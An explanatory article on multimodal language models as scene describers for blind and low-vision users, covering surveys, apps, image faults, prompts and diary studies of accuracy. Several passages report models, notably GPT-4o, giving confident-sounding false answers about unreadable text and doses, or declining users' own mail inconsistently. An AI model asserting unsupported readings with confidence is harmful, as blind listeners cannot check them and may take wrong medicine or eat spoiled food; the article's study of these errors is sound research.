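# Multimodal language models as scene describers for blind people: photographs, hallucinations and live video

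## How a model turns a photograph into a spoken description

Multimodal language models take in images, and often sound or video, as well as text, and answer in words. Blind and low-vision people (people with no useful sight, or with sight that glasses cannot correct enough for daily tasks) use them to find out what is in front of them. The user takes a photograph with a phone or camera glasses, or selects a picture already on the screen. A synthetic voice then reads out a scene description, an account of what the picture shows, and the user can ask questions about it. Most of the appeal is that no sighted person has to be around, but this is also the source of the trouble, because the listener usually has no quick way to tell a good description from a bad one.

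The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults, with and without disabilities, between July and October 2025. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, reported that 79% of the blind and low-vision respondents used AI for visual descriptions, and that 51% of those users did so every day. The most common purpose was reading text, at 93%. Describing photographs and describing scenes were each at 78%, and 76% wanted details of an object, such as what is in a can.

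The 79% is not a share of all blind people. The foundation looked for adults who already used AI at least occasionally, and about 72% of the whole sample had a bachelor's degree or more (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, *The AI Quagmire*, 2026). WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) covers people who use screen readers, the software that reads a phone's or computer's display aloud. Of its 1,780 respondents, 60% commonly used AI to generate image descriptions. More than half of that group rated their own screen-reader skills as advanced, so both surveys probably lean towards confident users.

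### Apps, screen readers and glasses

Two phone apps appear often in the research. One is Be My AI, which is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind users to sighted volunteers by video call. In March, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had passed one million blind or low-vision users and ten million volunteers. The user count includes people who have never opened the AI function. Be My Eyes's own timeline lists 500,000 users in May 2023, two months after Be My AI launched, so the user base doubled in under three years. That growth roughly fits the chief executive's estimate of around 16,000 new users a month, reported in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*.

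The other app, Seeing AI, is free on iPhone and Android. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* page describes it as an "ongoing research project" for reading, describing photographs and identifying products. The page gives no user count to compare with the Be My Eyes figure.

Screen readers now do some of the same work without a separate app. In 2024, Google added descriptions from its Gemini model to TalkBack, the Android screen reader, and a year later it let users ask follow-up questions about the images. Ghosh (2025), in *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*, gives the example of a friend's photo of a new guitar: the user hears a description, then asks about the make and colour. In May, Apple (2026) previewed similar features for its VoiceOver screen reader, planned for release later in the year, with fuller descriptions of photographs and scanned bills and a button for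 asking about whatever the camera is pointing at. Apple warns users in the small print not to rely on it in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition.

Smart glasses put the camera in the frame and the speaker by the ear, which leaves both hands free for a cane or a dog. Be My Eyes and Meta announced a partnership in September 2024, and Be My Eyes now works on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Charities have begun giving these away. *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit* (Lindblom, 2026) reported a gift of 20 pairs to veterans with vision loss in September. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence* (2026), an 87-year-old learning to use AI glasses had one pressing question, which began "Will I be able to read". Some newer products on phones and glasses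 use live video instead of a single photograph.

### From crowd workers to captions

Blind people were sending photographs and questions to strangers more than a decade before a language model could answer them. VizWiz, a phone app that academic researchers presented in 2010, passed a picture and a question to sighted crowd workers. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a later analysis of over 40,000 VizWiz questions. The analysis found that people wanted things identified, described or read out, and that another group of questions could not be answered from the photograph.

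Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* that VizWiz replies often arrived late and that each exchange allowed only one photograph and one question. Someone whose photograph missed the crucial line of a label had to start again.

Video calls fixed that. Be My Eyes launched in 2015 with volunteers, and Aira offers trained, paid agents. In this arrangement, called remote sighted assistance, a sighted person sees the user's camera view over a call and can ask what the user wants to know or have them tilt the phone. But someone has to be free to take the call, and that person then sees private things like a bank letter or a messy bedroom. Some users would also rather not ask. One woman in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues had plenty of family and friends but saw no reason to bother them when she had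 "a piece of technology that can describe it to me".

In 2017 Microsoft released Seeing AI, which used software instead of human helpers. Before language models, according to Shaikh's *What's new with Seeing AI*, it read printed text, menus, street signs and handwriting, identified banknotes, looked up products by barcode, and guessed people's moods. For general scenes it used a captioning model, which turns a photograph into one short sentence.

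Those sentences were often poor. Gonzalez and colleagues built a research app on the Microsoft captioning service that Seeing AI used and gave it to 16 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. After each caption, participants recorded where they were, what they had wanted to know, and how much they trusted it. Two researchers scored the captions in 316 diary entries against the photographs, from 1 (no match with what a sighted person would perceive) to 3 (mostly a match). Of these, 101 captions (32%) scored a 3 and 114 scored a 1. On average, participants rated the captions 2.43 out of 4 for trust and 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction.

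The 32% figure measures how closely captions resemble a sighted person's impression, which is not quite the same as how useful they are. Someone who knows they are holding a shirt may only need its colour, and can pick that out of an otherwise bad caption. The figure also comes from one company's captioner, used mostly in people's homes. It is still the best available baseline for everyday use just before language models arrived.

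Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera, read every word of flat print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

Be My AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, arrived in March 2023, and users' expectations changed quickly. By October, Seeing AI had a "More Info" button that fetched a detailed description after the usual short caption. In *Seeing AI has got more AI*, Nason (2023) found the button far less useful than Be My AI because it didn't allow follow-up questions. Redmond, who trains blind people to use technology, heard Seeing AI users say they wanted Be My AI on their phones instead. Version 5.2 of Seeing AI did at least let users ask questions about a scanned document.

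### From pixels to words

One participant took a diary photograph of his kitchen sink to test the captioner. He knew there were dishes, and silverware in a measuring cup, but the caption mentioned none of it. The same photograph can illustrate how a multimodal language model would describe a picture.

Commercial developers publish little about how their models work. Most open models, whose designs are public, work in the same basic way, and commercial models probably differ from them mainly in the details. The numbers here come from LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is small and old by current standards but easy to understand.

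The app sends the photograph to a server together with a prompt, a written instruction that the user may never hear. The photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. The software shrinks this grid to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, or 576 in total, each 14 pixels wide. In a photograph of a kitchen sink, one patch might show part of a plate's rim, another a few fork handles and another part of the tap. Shrinking the photograph may erase small print, such as the label on a bottle of washing-up liquid, before the main model processes the image. Newer models therefore also cut a large photograph into tiles and process each tile at higher resolution.

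Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. The vectors at first reflect colours and edges. As they pass through the encoder's layers, each one picks up information from the others, so the vector for a patch of shiny vertical strips comes to reflect that the strips are inside something transparent with red markings. The encoder learned to do this from a very large collection of web images paired with their captions, so it tends to preserve the kind of information that captions mention.

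A small connecting network then converts the patch vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The software also splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The language model receives all these vectors as one sequence, with 576 from the photograph of the sink followed by a couple of dozen from "Describe this image for a blind person" and whatever else the developer wrote.

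From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again for the next. If $I$ stands for the image, $q$ for the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ for the tokens of the description, the probability of the whole description is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid I,q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

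Each new token depends on the picture, the prompt and everything the model has already produced. Suppose the description so far is "A kitchen sink with dirty dishes and silverware in a". The image patches make "measuring" or "cup" more likely. But in the text the model learned from, silverware near a sink is very often in a drying rack, which makes "drying rack" more likely. This influence is called the language prior, the tendency to predict words from patterns in text regardless of what the image shows. With a sharp, well-lit photograph, the patches should have the stronger influence. With a dark one, the model may produce "drying rack", and the next words will then build on the rack as though it were there. The basic loop has no step that compares the finished sentence with the photograph, although some recent models write out intermediate reasoning or zoom in on part of the image before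 they answer.

Finally, the phone's speech software reads the text aloud without conveying each word's probability, so a word the model chose with 95% probability sounds the same as one it chose with 30%.

Follow-up questions are handled the same way. VisionPal, the research app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a later diary study, sent the photograph and the entire conversation to the model again with every new question. So the model can use the photograph for each new answer, but its input also includes its earlier answers and any mistakes in them.

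### What the captioner could not do

The important change in that formula is $q$, the question, which lets a language model's answer depend on what the user asks. A captioner cannot take a question, so the man who wants to know whether there is a sharp knife among the forks in the sink gets the same sentence as everyone else.

Language models also changed how apps read text. The captioning app in the 2024 diary study could detect text in a photograph but could not read it, and Seeing AI had separate functions for reading and describing. A language model can interpret the words using the object they are printed on and the user's reason for asking. In Apple's demonstration, the user points the camera at an energy bill, asks how much it is for, and gets the total and the due date without listening to the rest of the page.

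Some questions also require knowledge that is not in the picture. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI and taught them to state their purpose along with the question. One sample question was "I want to gain muscle. Is this a good option of food?" To answer that about a snack box, the model has to combine the label with what it learned about nutrition from text.

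Be My AI opens with a long description whether or not the user wants one, and its responses in that study were more than ten times as long as what participants typed or said. Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* describes using Be My AI to get through tax documents and to find a free bar stool "without groping anyone". It calls the descriptions absurdly detailed and mostly accurate, with an occasional wild guess.

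### Hallucination, omission and abstention

A hallucination is a statement in a description or answer that the image does not support. One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind survey photographed a tube of ointment, asked for the directions, and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The answer is worded like typical medicine directions, as one would expect from a system that builds text from likely continuations. The respondent caught the error because ointment is not chewed. A wrong strength for a box of tablets would have been much harder to catch. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions in that survey, 61 reported a mistake that had hurt them in some way.

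An omission is something visible that the user needed but the description left out. The dishes in the sink are a mild case, since the man knew they were there. Another participant in the same study wanted to go into a chapel alone. She photographed the interior, heard no mention of people, and concluded that it was empty. The photograph shows that she was right, but her reasoning only works if the captioner reliably mentions people when they are present, and a captioner that can miss a sinkful of dishes may also miss people.

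An abstention is a model's explicit statement that it cannot or will not give the information asked for. Abstaining is often right, for instance when a label is too blurred to read, but it can also be a nuisance. GPT-4o declined to identify the names or addresses on some VisionPal users' own mail, while for other users it read out salary details and the full name on a medical label.

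## Taking the photograph and asking for the first description

The user first decides, by touch, memory and guesswork, what to point the camera at, how far away to hold it and, with a packet or bottle, which side to turn towards the lens. Some general-purpose apps, such as ChatGPT, accept a question along with the picture, while others describe the picture first and take questions afterwards.

In March 2025, Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States about using AI to identify products such as food and toiletries (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2025). Two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest step. Most people needed two or three photographs, and getting the information most commonly took two to four minutes.

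### How photographs go wrong

The largest count of faults comes from VizWiz, the crowd-worker app. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five workers mark any faults in each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs, and counted a fault if at least two of them marked it. Part of the subject was out of the frame in 55.6% of the photographs, 41.0% were blurred, and 17.5% needed turning. Another 5.6% were too dark and 5.3% too bright, and a finger or another object blocked the view in 3.6%.

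One photograph can have several faults, and since two votes were enough, some photographs counted as both faulty and fault-free. That probably explains why the overall share with any fault, 51.6%, is lower than the share with bad framing. The workers could not make out the content of 14.8% of the photographs. The rarer faults were the most likely to make a photograph unrecognisable. Just over 40% of the photographs with bad light or an obstruction were unrecognisable, compared with 8.3% of the rotated ones, because sighted people can tilt their heads to view a rotated photograph.

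These pictures came from much older phones. Newer cameras focus faster and work better in dim light, so the figures for blur and darkness are probably too high for today. Framing has probably improved least, because the user still has to aim the camera.

To measure how each fault affects accuracy, Garg and colleagues had four models identify the packaged products in 1,859 VizWiz photographs. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, for example light red kidney beans from Great Value. The set included only photographs that most of the sighted workers had been able to describe. The two commercial models, both from 2025, scored as follows.

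| Fault in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% |

Across all 1,130 flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 was right 74.9% of the time and Gemini 71.7%. The two open models did far worse. Llama 3.2 90B was right 44.1% of the time and Molmo 72B 36.1%. Newer models may cope better with blur, but they can only infer a word outside the picture.

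Blur makes small print unreadable first. Large brand lettering often stays legible, so the description may name the right brand but give the wrong flavour or omit it. Blur sometimes causes a model to misidentify the product itself, as when Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup.

A framing error of a few centimetres can decide whether a model gets an object right. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways photograph of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in which half of the "M" was outside the frame. Three of the four got it right in a second photograph that was equally blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M".

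Glare and curved surfaces cause different problems. On clean photographs, GPT-4.1 identified products with rounded labels as reliably as those with flat ones. But the model needs only the name to identify a bottle of eye drops, while the instructions continue round the side, out of the camera's view. Survey respondents described repeatedly turning cans to piece the text together.

Photographing the wrong side of a packet needn't prevent identification either. GPT-4.1 identified the product in 29 of 30 clean photographs that showed a flat panel of dense text, such as a nutrition table. The wrong side is a problem when the user wants information printed on another one. One participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues photographed a razor box three times to get the instructions for use, never captured the right panel, and gave up.

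### Help with aiming the camera

Google's Guided Frame, in the camera app on Pixel phones, helps users aim the camera. It looks for a face or an object in the preview, speaks directions such as moving the phone up or to the right, and takes the picture when the subject is in position. This deals with poor framing, the most common fault in the VizWiz photographs, but a well-centred photograph of a box of rice won't help a user who wants the cooking time if it is printed on the back.

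Seeing AI uses beeps to guide an object or a barcode into view. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 14 people praised the beeps and 27 had mixed or negative experiences. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Some said the beeps signalled the alignment incorrectly. Others objected to having to fit the whole object into the frame when they cared about only a small part of it. Fitting it all in also means holding the phone further away, which makes the print smaller.

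Be My AI comments on the photograph after the user has taken it. Of the 47 people who gave an opinion on these comments, 26 were positive. The rest mostly complained that they were told the photograph was unclear but not whether to change the light, the position or the angle. One respondent pointed out that for many people blind since birth, "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed.

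Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues saw the same thing in Be My AI's answers. When participants asked how to take a better picture, the app told them to hold the camera steady or make sure the room was well lit, even if the problem was that half the object was out of view. A woman trying to photograph bottles asked for advice, tried many angles and distances, and never got a readable picture. Still, when the first photograph lacked the needed information, sending more photographs solved 66% of the cases.

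Some people work out their own methods. One participant told the app that her next photograph would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down. This gave her a reference point she could feel. Some survey respondents had learned from Aira's agents how to angle the camera.

### What the prompt decides

The prompt largely determines how long the description is, what comes first and how detailed it is. Developers usually keep their prompts private, but Garg and colleagues published theirs, so readers can follow its effects on a real photograph. The photograph shows a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name running off the edge.

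Their prompt asked for the type of object, the product, the brand, the variety and visual features such as colour. It also told the model not to mention blur or an object being only partly visible. GPT-4.1 answered that this was a twelve-pack of Dr Pepper Zero in blue packaging, and the other three models all answered Pepsi. The prompt elicits the details a shopper wants in few words, and GPT-4.1 got the pack size right. But it also suppresses the warning that the brand name was out of view, which the user most needed to hear.

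Two other prompts, neither tested in that study, show how the description could change. "Describe this image for a blind person" would probably produce a paragraph about a blue cardboard carton, the word "zero" in white, and anything next to the carton. The user would learn about the surroundings and might also hear that the lettering is incomplete. But listening would take longer, because the useful part could come anywhere in the paragraph, and the model could still guess a brand.

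A third prompt might read: "The user is blind and wants to know which drink this is. Answer in one sentence. If the name is out of view, say so and say which way to move the camera." A good answer would report that the carton reads "zero" and that the brand name is out of view, and would tell the user where to point the phone. The user could then retake the photograph, but the answer would leave out the pack size, the colour and everything else in the picture. This prompt also works only for someone who already has a question, and the model may still fail to report that the name is missing.

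The ban on mentioning faults also affects how to read the accuracy figures, because without it a model might sometimes have asked for another photograph instead of naming the wrong brand. Models didn't always follow the ban. For one blurred photograph of a pot of yoghurt, GPT-4.1 described a pink top with a white ribbon and added that the brand was not identifiable. The answer was still wrong, because it called the pot an aluminium can.

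Telling the model that the user is blind may also help, though the evidence is thin. Be My AI tended to give positions such as "top left of the image", which are hard to use for someone who can't see where the image begins. A participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wrote that she was blind, couldn't see what was in the frame, and needed to know what was around the object. Be My AI then described nearby items and where the object was in relation to them. But she had also asked for the surroundings, and that request may have mattered more than saying she was blind.

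Developers can also edit an answer after the model has written it. *Audo-Sight* (2026) describes a research system with a second step that edits the text to suit blind listeners. After trials with eight legally blind people, the paper proposed combining that step with a better prompt, so that answers would not tell users to do things like follow signs. *Sighted by Default* (2025), a project that began with interviews with 15 visually impaired people, calls the underlying problem "implicit vision assumptions" in its subtitle.

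Blind people differ in what they want to hear. In the Be My AI study, a man who had lost his sight later in life wanted to know the exact shade of blue of his clothes, while a woman blind from birth only cared about broad colours such as black or red.

### The Maryland study of Be My AI

In October, *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information users needed. This fits work that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, a Maryland-led team, presented in April. Their paper supports Mirchandani's summary but also shows that most people eventually got what they wanted.

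The 11 participants first tried five tasks in a lab, such as finding an exit door, and then used Be My AI at home for ten days and kept diaries. They produced 418 exchanges, 363 of them from the diaries. In a typical diary exchange, the user entered 10 words and the app returned 160, counting every turn. That takes about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking rate, although many screen-reader users set their speech much faster.

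Much of the excess detail came from the app not accepting a question with the first photograph in versions 6.0 to 6.3. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One had taken a picture to find her keys in an unfamiliar room and got "a bunch of information that I did not want". Another wanted to ask about the protein in a product before taking the picture, so she could skip the rest of the label.

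Even so, 286 of the 363 diary exchanges were fairly short and ended with the user satisfied, after a median of two rounds. In 38 exchanges, some of them among those 286, the user asked nothing after the first description, and nearly all of those users already had what they needed. So the main drawback of the long descriptions was that they took time and patience. This could matter more in a rush, but participants said they were not in a hurry in about 85% of the exchanges, and most took place at home or somewhere else familiar.

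Many participants just asked a question, even after lessons in steering the answers. One participant, who had used the app for months, liked the idea of asking for less detail when she tried it in the lab, but recorded no such requests in her diary. A setting for shorter answers would probably reach more people than lessons in prompting.

### Which descriptions people prefer

An, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, asked eight blind and low-vision people in South Korea to compare descriptions meant to help them get around. They used clear photographs of pavements and interiors, arguing that the low-resolution VizWiz pictures no longer represent modern cameras. For each photograph, GPT-4o mini wrote a request that a blind pedestrian might make, and 24 sighted people checked the requests. Blind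 and low-vision participants later judged one of them, "I want to cross the street", an unlikely request.

Small open models, including LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, wrote the descriptions, and GPT-4o mini then revised them. In the first round, six participants each compared about ten pairs of drafts and revisions, scoring every description from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.65 for sufficient information, 3.11 for conciseness and 3.87 for overall quality, where higher is better, and 1.97 for fear and 2.09 for content the listener could not act on, where lower is better.

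Participants preferred the small models' drafts to the revisions more often than not. They said the revisions tended to add general warnings such as "Watch out for cars or pedestrians", which someone who walks with a white cane every day doesn't need. The paper's abstract says GPT-4o was not consistently preferred, but the experiment used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, and had it edit other models' text instead of starting from the photograph. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o, or any current large model, would do with a good prompt.

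All six asked for concise descriptions, yet the overall score correlated most strongly with sufficient information, and even that correlation was fairly weak (0.33). Pairs who judged the same questions agreed only 22% to 41% of the time. One person liked distances in steps and another wanted metres. Two who remembered seeing colours found them helpful, and others considered them irrelevant.

In the second round, two of the original participants and two new ones compared versions that differed in format, length or author. They chose descriptions with a fixed order (overview, main obstacles, step-by-step actions) in 8 of 12 comparisons, and human-written descriptions over a model's in 7 of 12. They disagreed about length again. On the same question, one person chose the longer version because it made them more cautious, and another chose the shorter one because it was easier to remember.

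With only eight people, those counts could easily have gone the other way. The researchers also removed descriptions that contained hallucinations before the first round, and nobody had to walk anywhere using what they heard. Still, the participants' disagreement is enough to show that a single default style will annoy somebody.

### A short first description or a full one

A short first description suits someone who knows what they are looking for. One of the Maryland participants, searching for her television remote, would have been happy to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so she could move on to the next photograph. Another said he "can't process at all" when answers are long and dense. Each extra sentence also gives the model another chance to hallucinate.

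A user cannot ask about something the description never mentioned. A woman in the same study photographed the view from her aeroplane seat and was delighted to discover that another plane was parked beside hers, which she had no reason to ask about beforehand. Another participant heard about decorative pillows on a sofa and then asked what colour they were. A one-line description of a living room would probably have left the pillows out.

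Follow-up questions also take more effort than designers may assume. In the VisionPal diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that many participants avoided starting a conversation because they didn't want to prompt the app repeatedly or dictate to a phone in public. One of them started only 6 conversations across 26 diary entries. People who avoid follow-up questions usually don't learn what the first description left out.

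The product survey by Garg and colleagues supports this. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), respondents rated the frequency of accurate descriptions that missed critical information at 3.82 on average, and of completely made-up ones at 2.66. Omissions were the most frequent error they reported, and perhaps also the easier kind to recognise. Longer descriptions don't necessarily prevent them. One respondent complained that the AI could read out everything on a lipstick except the colour's name.

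If the app accepted a question together with the photograph, much of the conflict would disappear, because it could answer briefly when there is a question and give an overview when there isn't. The overview can be short if it tells the user what else the app can describe. After Be My AI kept leaving out parts of a restaurant menu, a Maryland participant suggested that it do this by listing the sections first and then asking which one to read.

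Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Vision-Language Model based Environment Perception System for Visually Impaired People*, built a system that describes whole scenes. The user wears a camera on a pair of sunglasses and holds a phone. A long press on the screen takes a photograph, and a general description follows after about 4.4 seconds. The user can then explore the picture by sliding a finger across the screen. When the finger reaches a new object, the phone vibrates and speaks the object's name, at a volume that depends on how far away the object is. A double tap gives a detailed description of that object alone.

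With this design, someone can find a flowerpot that the general description left out without thinking to ask about flowerpots. A separate model supplies the names by dividing the picture into known kinds of object, so anything it does not recognise can still go unmentioned.

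## What people ask and how often the answers are right

When researchers first interviewed regular users of Be My AI, they heard about uses well beyond reading labels. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, spoke to 14 people who had used the app for at least two months. One man, who had once been kicked by a miniature horse, used it to check which way horses were facing in their stalls. A woman used it to check that the price tags were off her Christmas presents before she wrapped them. Another participant, who used to pretend to be pleased when opening Christmas cards, could now react to what was on them.

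The same people described mistakes. Be My AI told one woman there was an object behind her, but a sighted person confirmed there was nothing there. When it described a picture of another woman's home, it included things that didn't exist. Participants complained more often about vagueness. One who was looking for a particular office wanted the number on the door and was told "wall with door".

Interviews like these can't show how often the app was wrong, because people can only report the mistakes they noticed. Nobody reported that the app gave a wrong colour for clothes or make-up, but someone who can't see a colour may never find out that it was wrong. One man did learn that his tie had been misdescribed, but by a human volunteer who hadn't mentioned being colour-blind. The researchers also collected 20 descriptions from participants, but only four came with the photograph needed to check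 them.

Finding the error rate requires comparing each answer with its photograph, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did in the VisionPal diary study.

### How the VisionPal study worked

Twenty people aged 19 to 75 used the VisionPal app for two weeks each between October and December 2024. Thirteen were blind and seven had low vision, and all had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. Users took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description from GPT-4o, and could then ask follow-up questions in a chat. Afterwards they answered a short survey about where they were, what they had wanted to know, how satisfied they were, and how much they trusted the information. The app sent them daily reminders to use it.

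The diary study produced 551 entries, 446 of them with a completed survey. Because the app saved the photograph and the conversation, the researchers could check the descriptions and answers themselves.

They gave each first description a score of 3 if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. Their example is a photograph of an overhead luggage bin on an aeroplane. A description with the right seat label scores 3, one with the wrong seat number scores 2, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong scores 1.

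Some follow-up questions could not be answered from the photograph, so the researchers classified each one as answerable or unanswerable. In their example, a picture of a cat can show whether it is awake but not what emotion it is feeling. Questions also counted as unanswerable if the photograph was too blurred, was taken too close, or left out what the user was asking about. Of the 626 questions participants asked, 549 were answerable.

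The researchers then sorted the responses to those 549 questions into categories. A correct answer addressed the whole question without errors. A partly correct one, such as a list of only some of the colours in a shirt, was incomplete but contained nothing false. A partly incorrect answer mixed true and false information, and an incorrect one was entirely false. The remaining categories were abstentions, replies that ignored the question, and technical failures.

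The accuracy figures therefore leave out 77 questions that could not be answered from the photograph. GPT-4o should have declined to answer most of these, but according to the paper it tended to give confident-sounding answers even when text was unreadable. Leaving these questions out makes the model look more accurate than it would be in everyday use.

### The first descriptions were nearly all accurate

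Of the first descriptions, 505 (91.8%) contained no hallucination, 41 contained one, and four contained more than one. One of those four described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76 out of 5. Both ratings were well above those for the captioning app in the team's earlier study. Satisfaction with that app averaged 2.76. Trust in it averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.07 for the new rating when converted to the same scale.

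The paper also compares accuracy, at 2.9 out of 3 for VisionPal and just under 2 for the captioner, but the two scales don't measure the same thing. The captioner's scale compared captions with a sighted person's impression, so leaving out something important could lower the score. VisionPal's scale counted only false statements, so a description that mentioned the table but left out the medicine on it would still get full marks. VisionPal's prompt also specified a single sentence, which leaves little room for mistakes. Still, the captioner's descriptions were single sentences too, and many were badly wrong, so the improvement is real even if these scores can't show how large it is.

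### What people used it for

About two-thirds of the entries came from participants' own homes or those of friends and family. The most common goals participants stated were identifying something (21% of entries) and reading text or graphics (14%). These percentages give each participant equal weight so that heavy users don't dominate.

The individual entries make it clearer why people like these apps. One man who was about to move house photographed his boxes, some labelled and some not, and asked where to find the one from Chewy, a pet-supplies retailer. He had also put old furniture outside to give away. To find out whether anyone had collected it, he asked if there was a patch of dirt next to the pavement.

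A Paralympic athlete used the app in the gym to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. A man who makes clay sculptures wanted to know how his work would look to sighted people, including the size of a mug's handle compared with its body. He started 46 conversations, more than anyone else. Eight participants photographed their computer screens when their screen readers failed.

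Some inaccurate answers were still helpful. A man on a plane asked about the order of the buttons above his seat. The answer was wrong, but he said it helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he called this kind of access potentially "life-changing". A participant setting up a printer at home was less forgiving. He got detailed instructions for changing the ink cartridge, some of them wrong, and was told about braille markings that the printer did not have.

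People ask Be My AI different questions from those they asked crowd workers. In the Be My AI diaries that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected, people asked for more description in about 40% of exchanges and for specific text in about 20%. They asked what something was in only 9%, compared with 44% in a sample of VizWiz questions. Be My AI usually names the object before the user asks anything, so the remaining questions tend to be about details. About 10% of exchanges involved finding an object or working out which way it was facing, although the app's terms say it is not a mobility aid.

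### How often the follow-up answers were wrong

VisionPal's users asked at least one question in 375 of the 551 entries. This is what happened to the 549 questions that the photographs could answer:

| Outcome | Questions | Share of all questions | Share of questions that got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% | 66.5% |
| Partly correct, nothing false | 35 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Partly incorrect | 43 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
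| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.8% | – |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% | – |
| Question ignored | 4 | 0.7% | – |

The two incorrect rows add up to 122 answers with false information in them. The paper's main error rate of 22.2% is 122 out of all 549 questions, including 81 that got no answer. Among the 468 questions that did get an answer, the error rate is 26.1%.

Both figures are correct. About 22% of all questions received a false answer, and about 26% of the answers given were false. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have just heard. The gap would widen if a model abstained more often. For example, a model that abstained on half the questions and got half of its answers wrong would have an error rate of 25% by the first method and 50% by the second.

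Accuracy varied a lot with the kind of question. Answers about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, were correct 77.1% of the time. The model was right 68.3% of the time when people asked it to confirm something, such as whether there were two men in a picture, and 57.9% of the time when they asked what something was. Only 21 questions were about where an object was, and roughly a third of the answers to these contained something false.

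### Reading text

Reading was the most common request and had the worst results. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, 64 got a correct or partly correct answer, 54 got an answer containing false information, and the model declined to answer 28. The error rate was 34.6% for all reading questions and 46% for those that got an answer. The equivalent figure for all other questions was 19%.

The researchers had judged that all 156 questions could be answered from the photographs, so bad photographs don't explain most of these failures.

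The mistakes were often small, such as a wrong number in an address, a wrong cooking time, or the wrong number of servings. In the paper's example of a medicine error, the two doses are 100 mg and 200 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so the answer would not have sounded odd, which makes a mistake like this more dangerous than an absurd one.

SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey who had used AI to read tax forms that a screen reader could not handle. The respondent said the AI's errors would have caused "serious tax filing mistakes" if a human had not checked the information.

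In the best-known error in the VisionPal diaries, a participant wanted to know if his cheese was still fresh and asked, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" The app replied that there was no visible blue mould, but a friend nearby looked and saw some. The word "visible" makes it sound as if the model had inspected the cheese carefully and was reporting only what it could make out, but to a person about to eat the cheese, the answer meant the same as a plain no.

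### Why a good first sentence is a poor guide

In this study, the first description was right more than nine times in ten, but that was not a good reason to trust what came next, partly because of the task itself.

A model describing a photograph can stick to what is large and clear. It might describe a picture of a box of tablets as "a white medicine box on a kitchen counter", which is true and would score 3, without having to read the small print. If the user then asks for the dose, the answer depends on one line of that print, and the model can't choose something easier to describe.

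The questions also skew towards harder cases, because someone who learns everything she needs from the first sentence has no reason to ask more. People asked follow-ups when the description was too general. For example, one description called a figurine an anime character, and the user wanted to know which one. The 26% is therefore GPT-4o's error rate on the things people still needed to know, not on everything visible in the photographs.

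Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, because it rewards answers that people like, and people tend to dislike "I am unsure". They also cite research showing that models become less reliable as conversations get longer. Conversation length probably explains little here, since the average conversation contained fewer than two questions.

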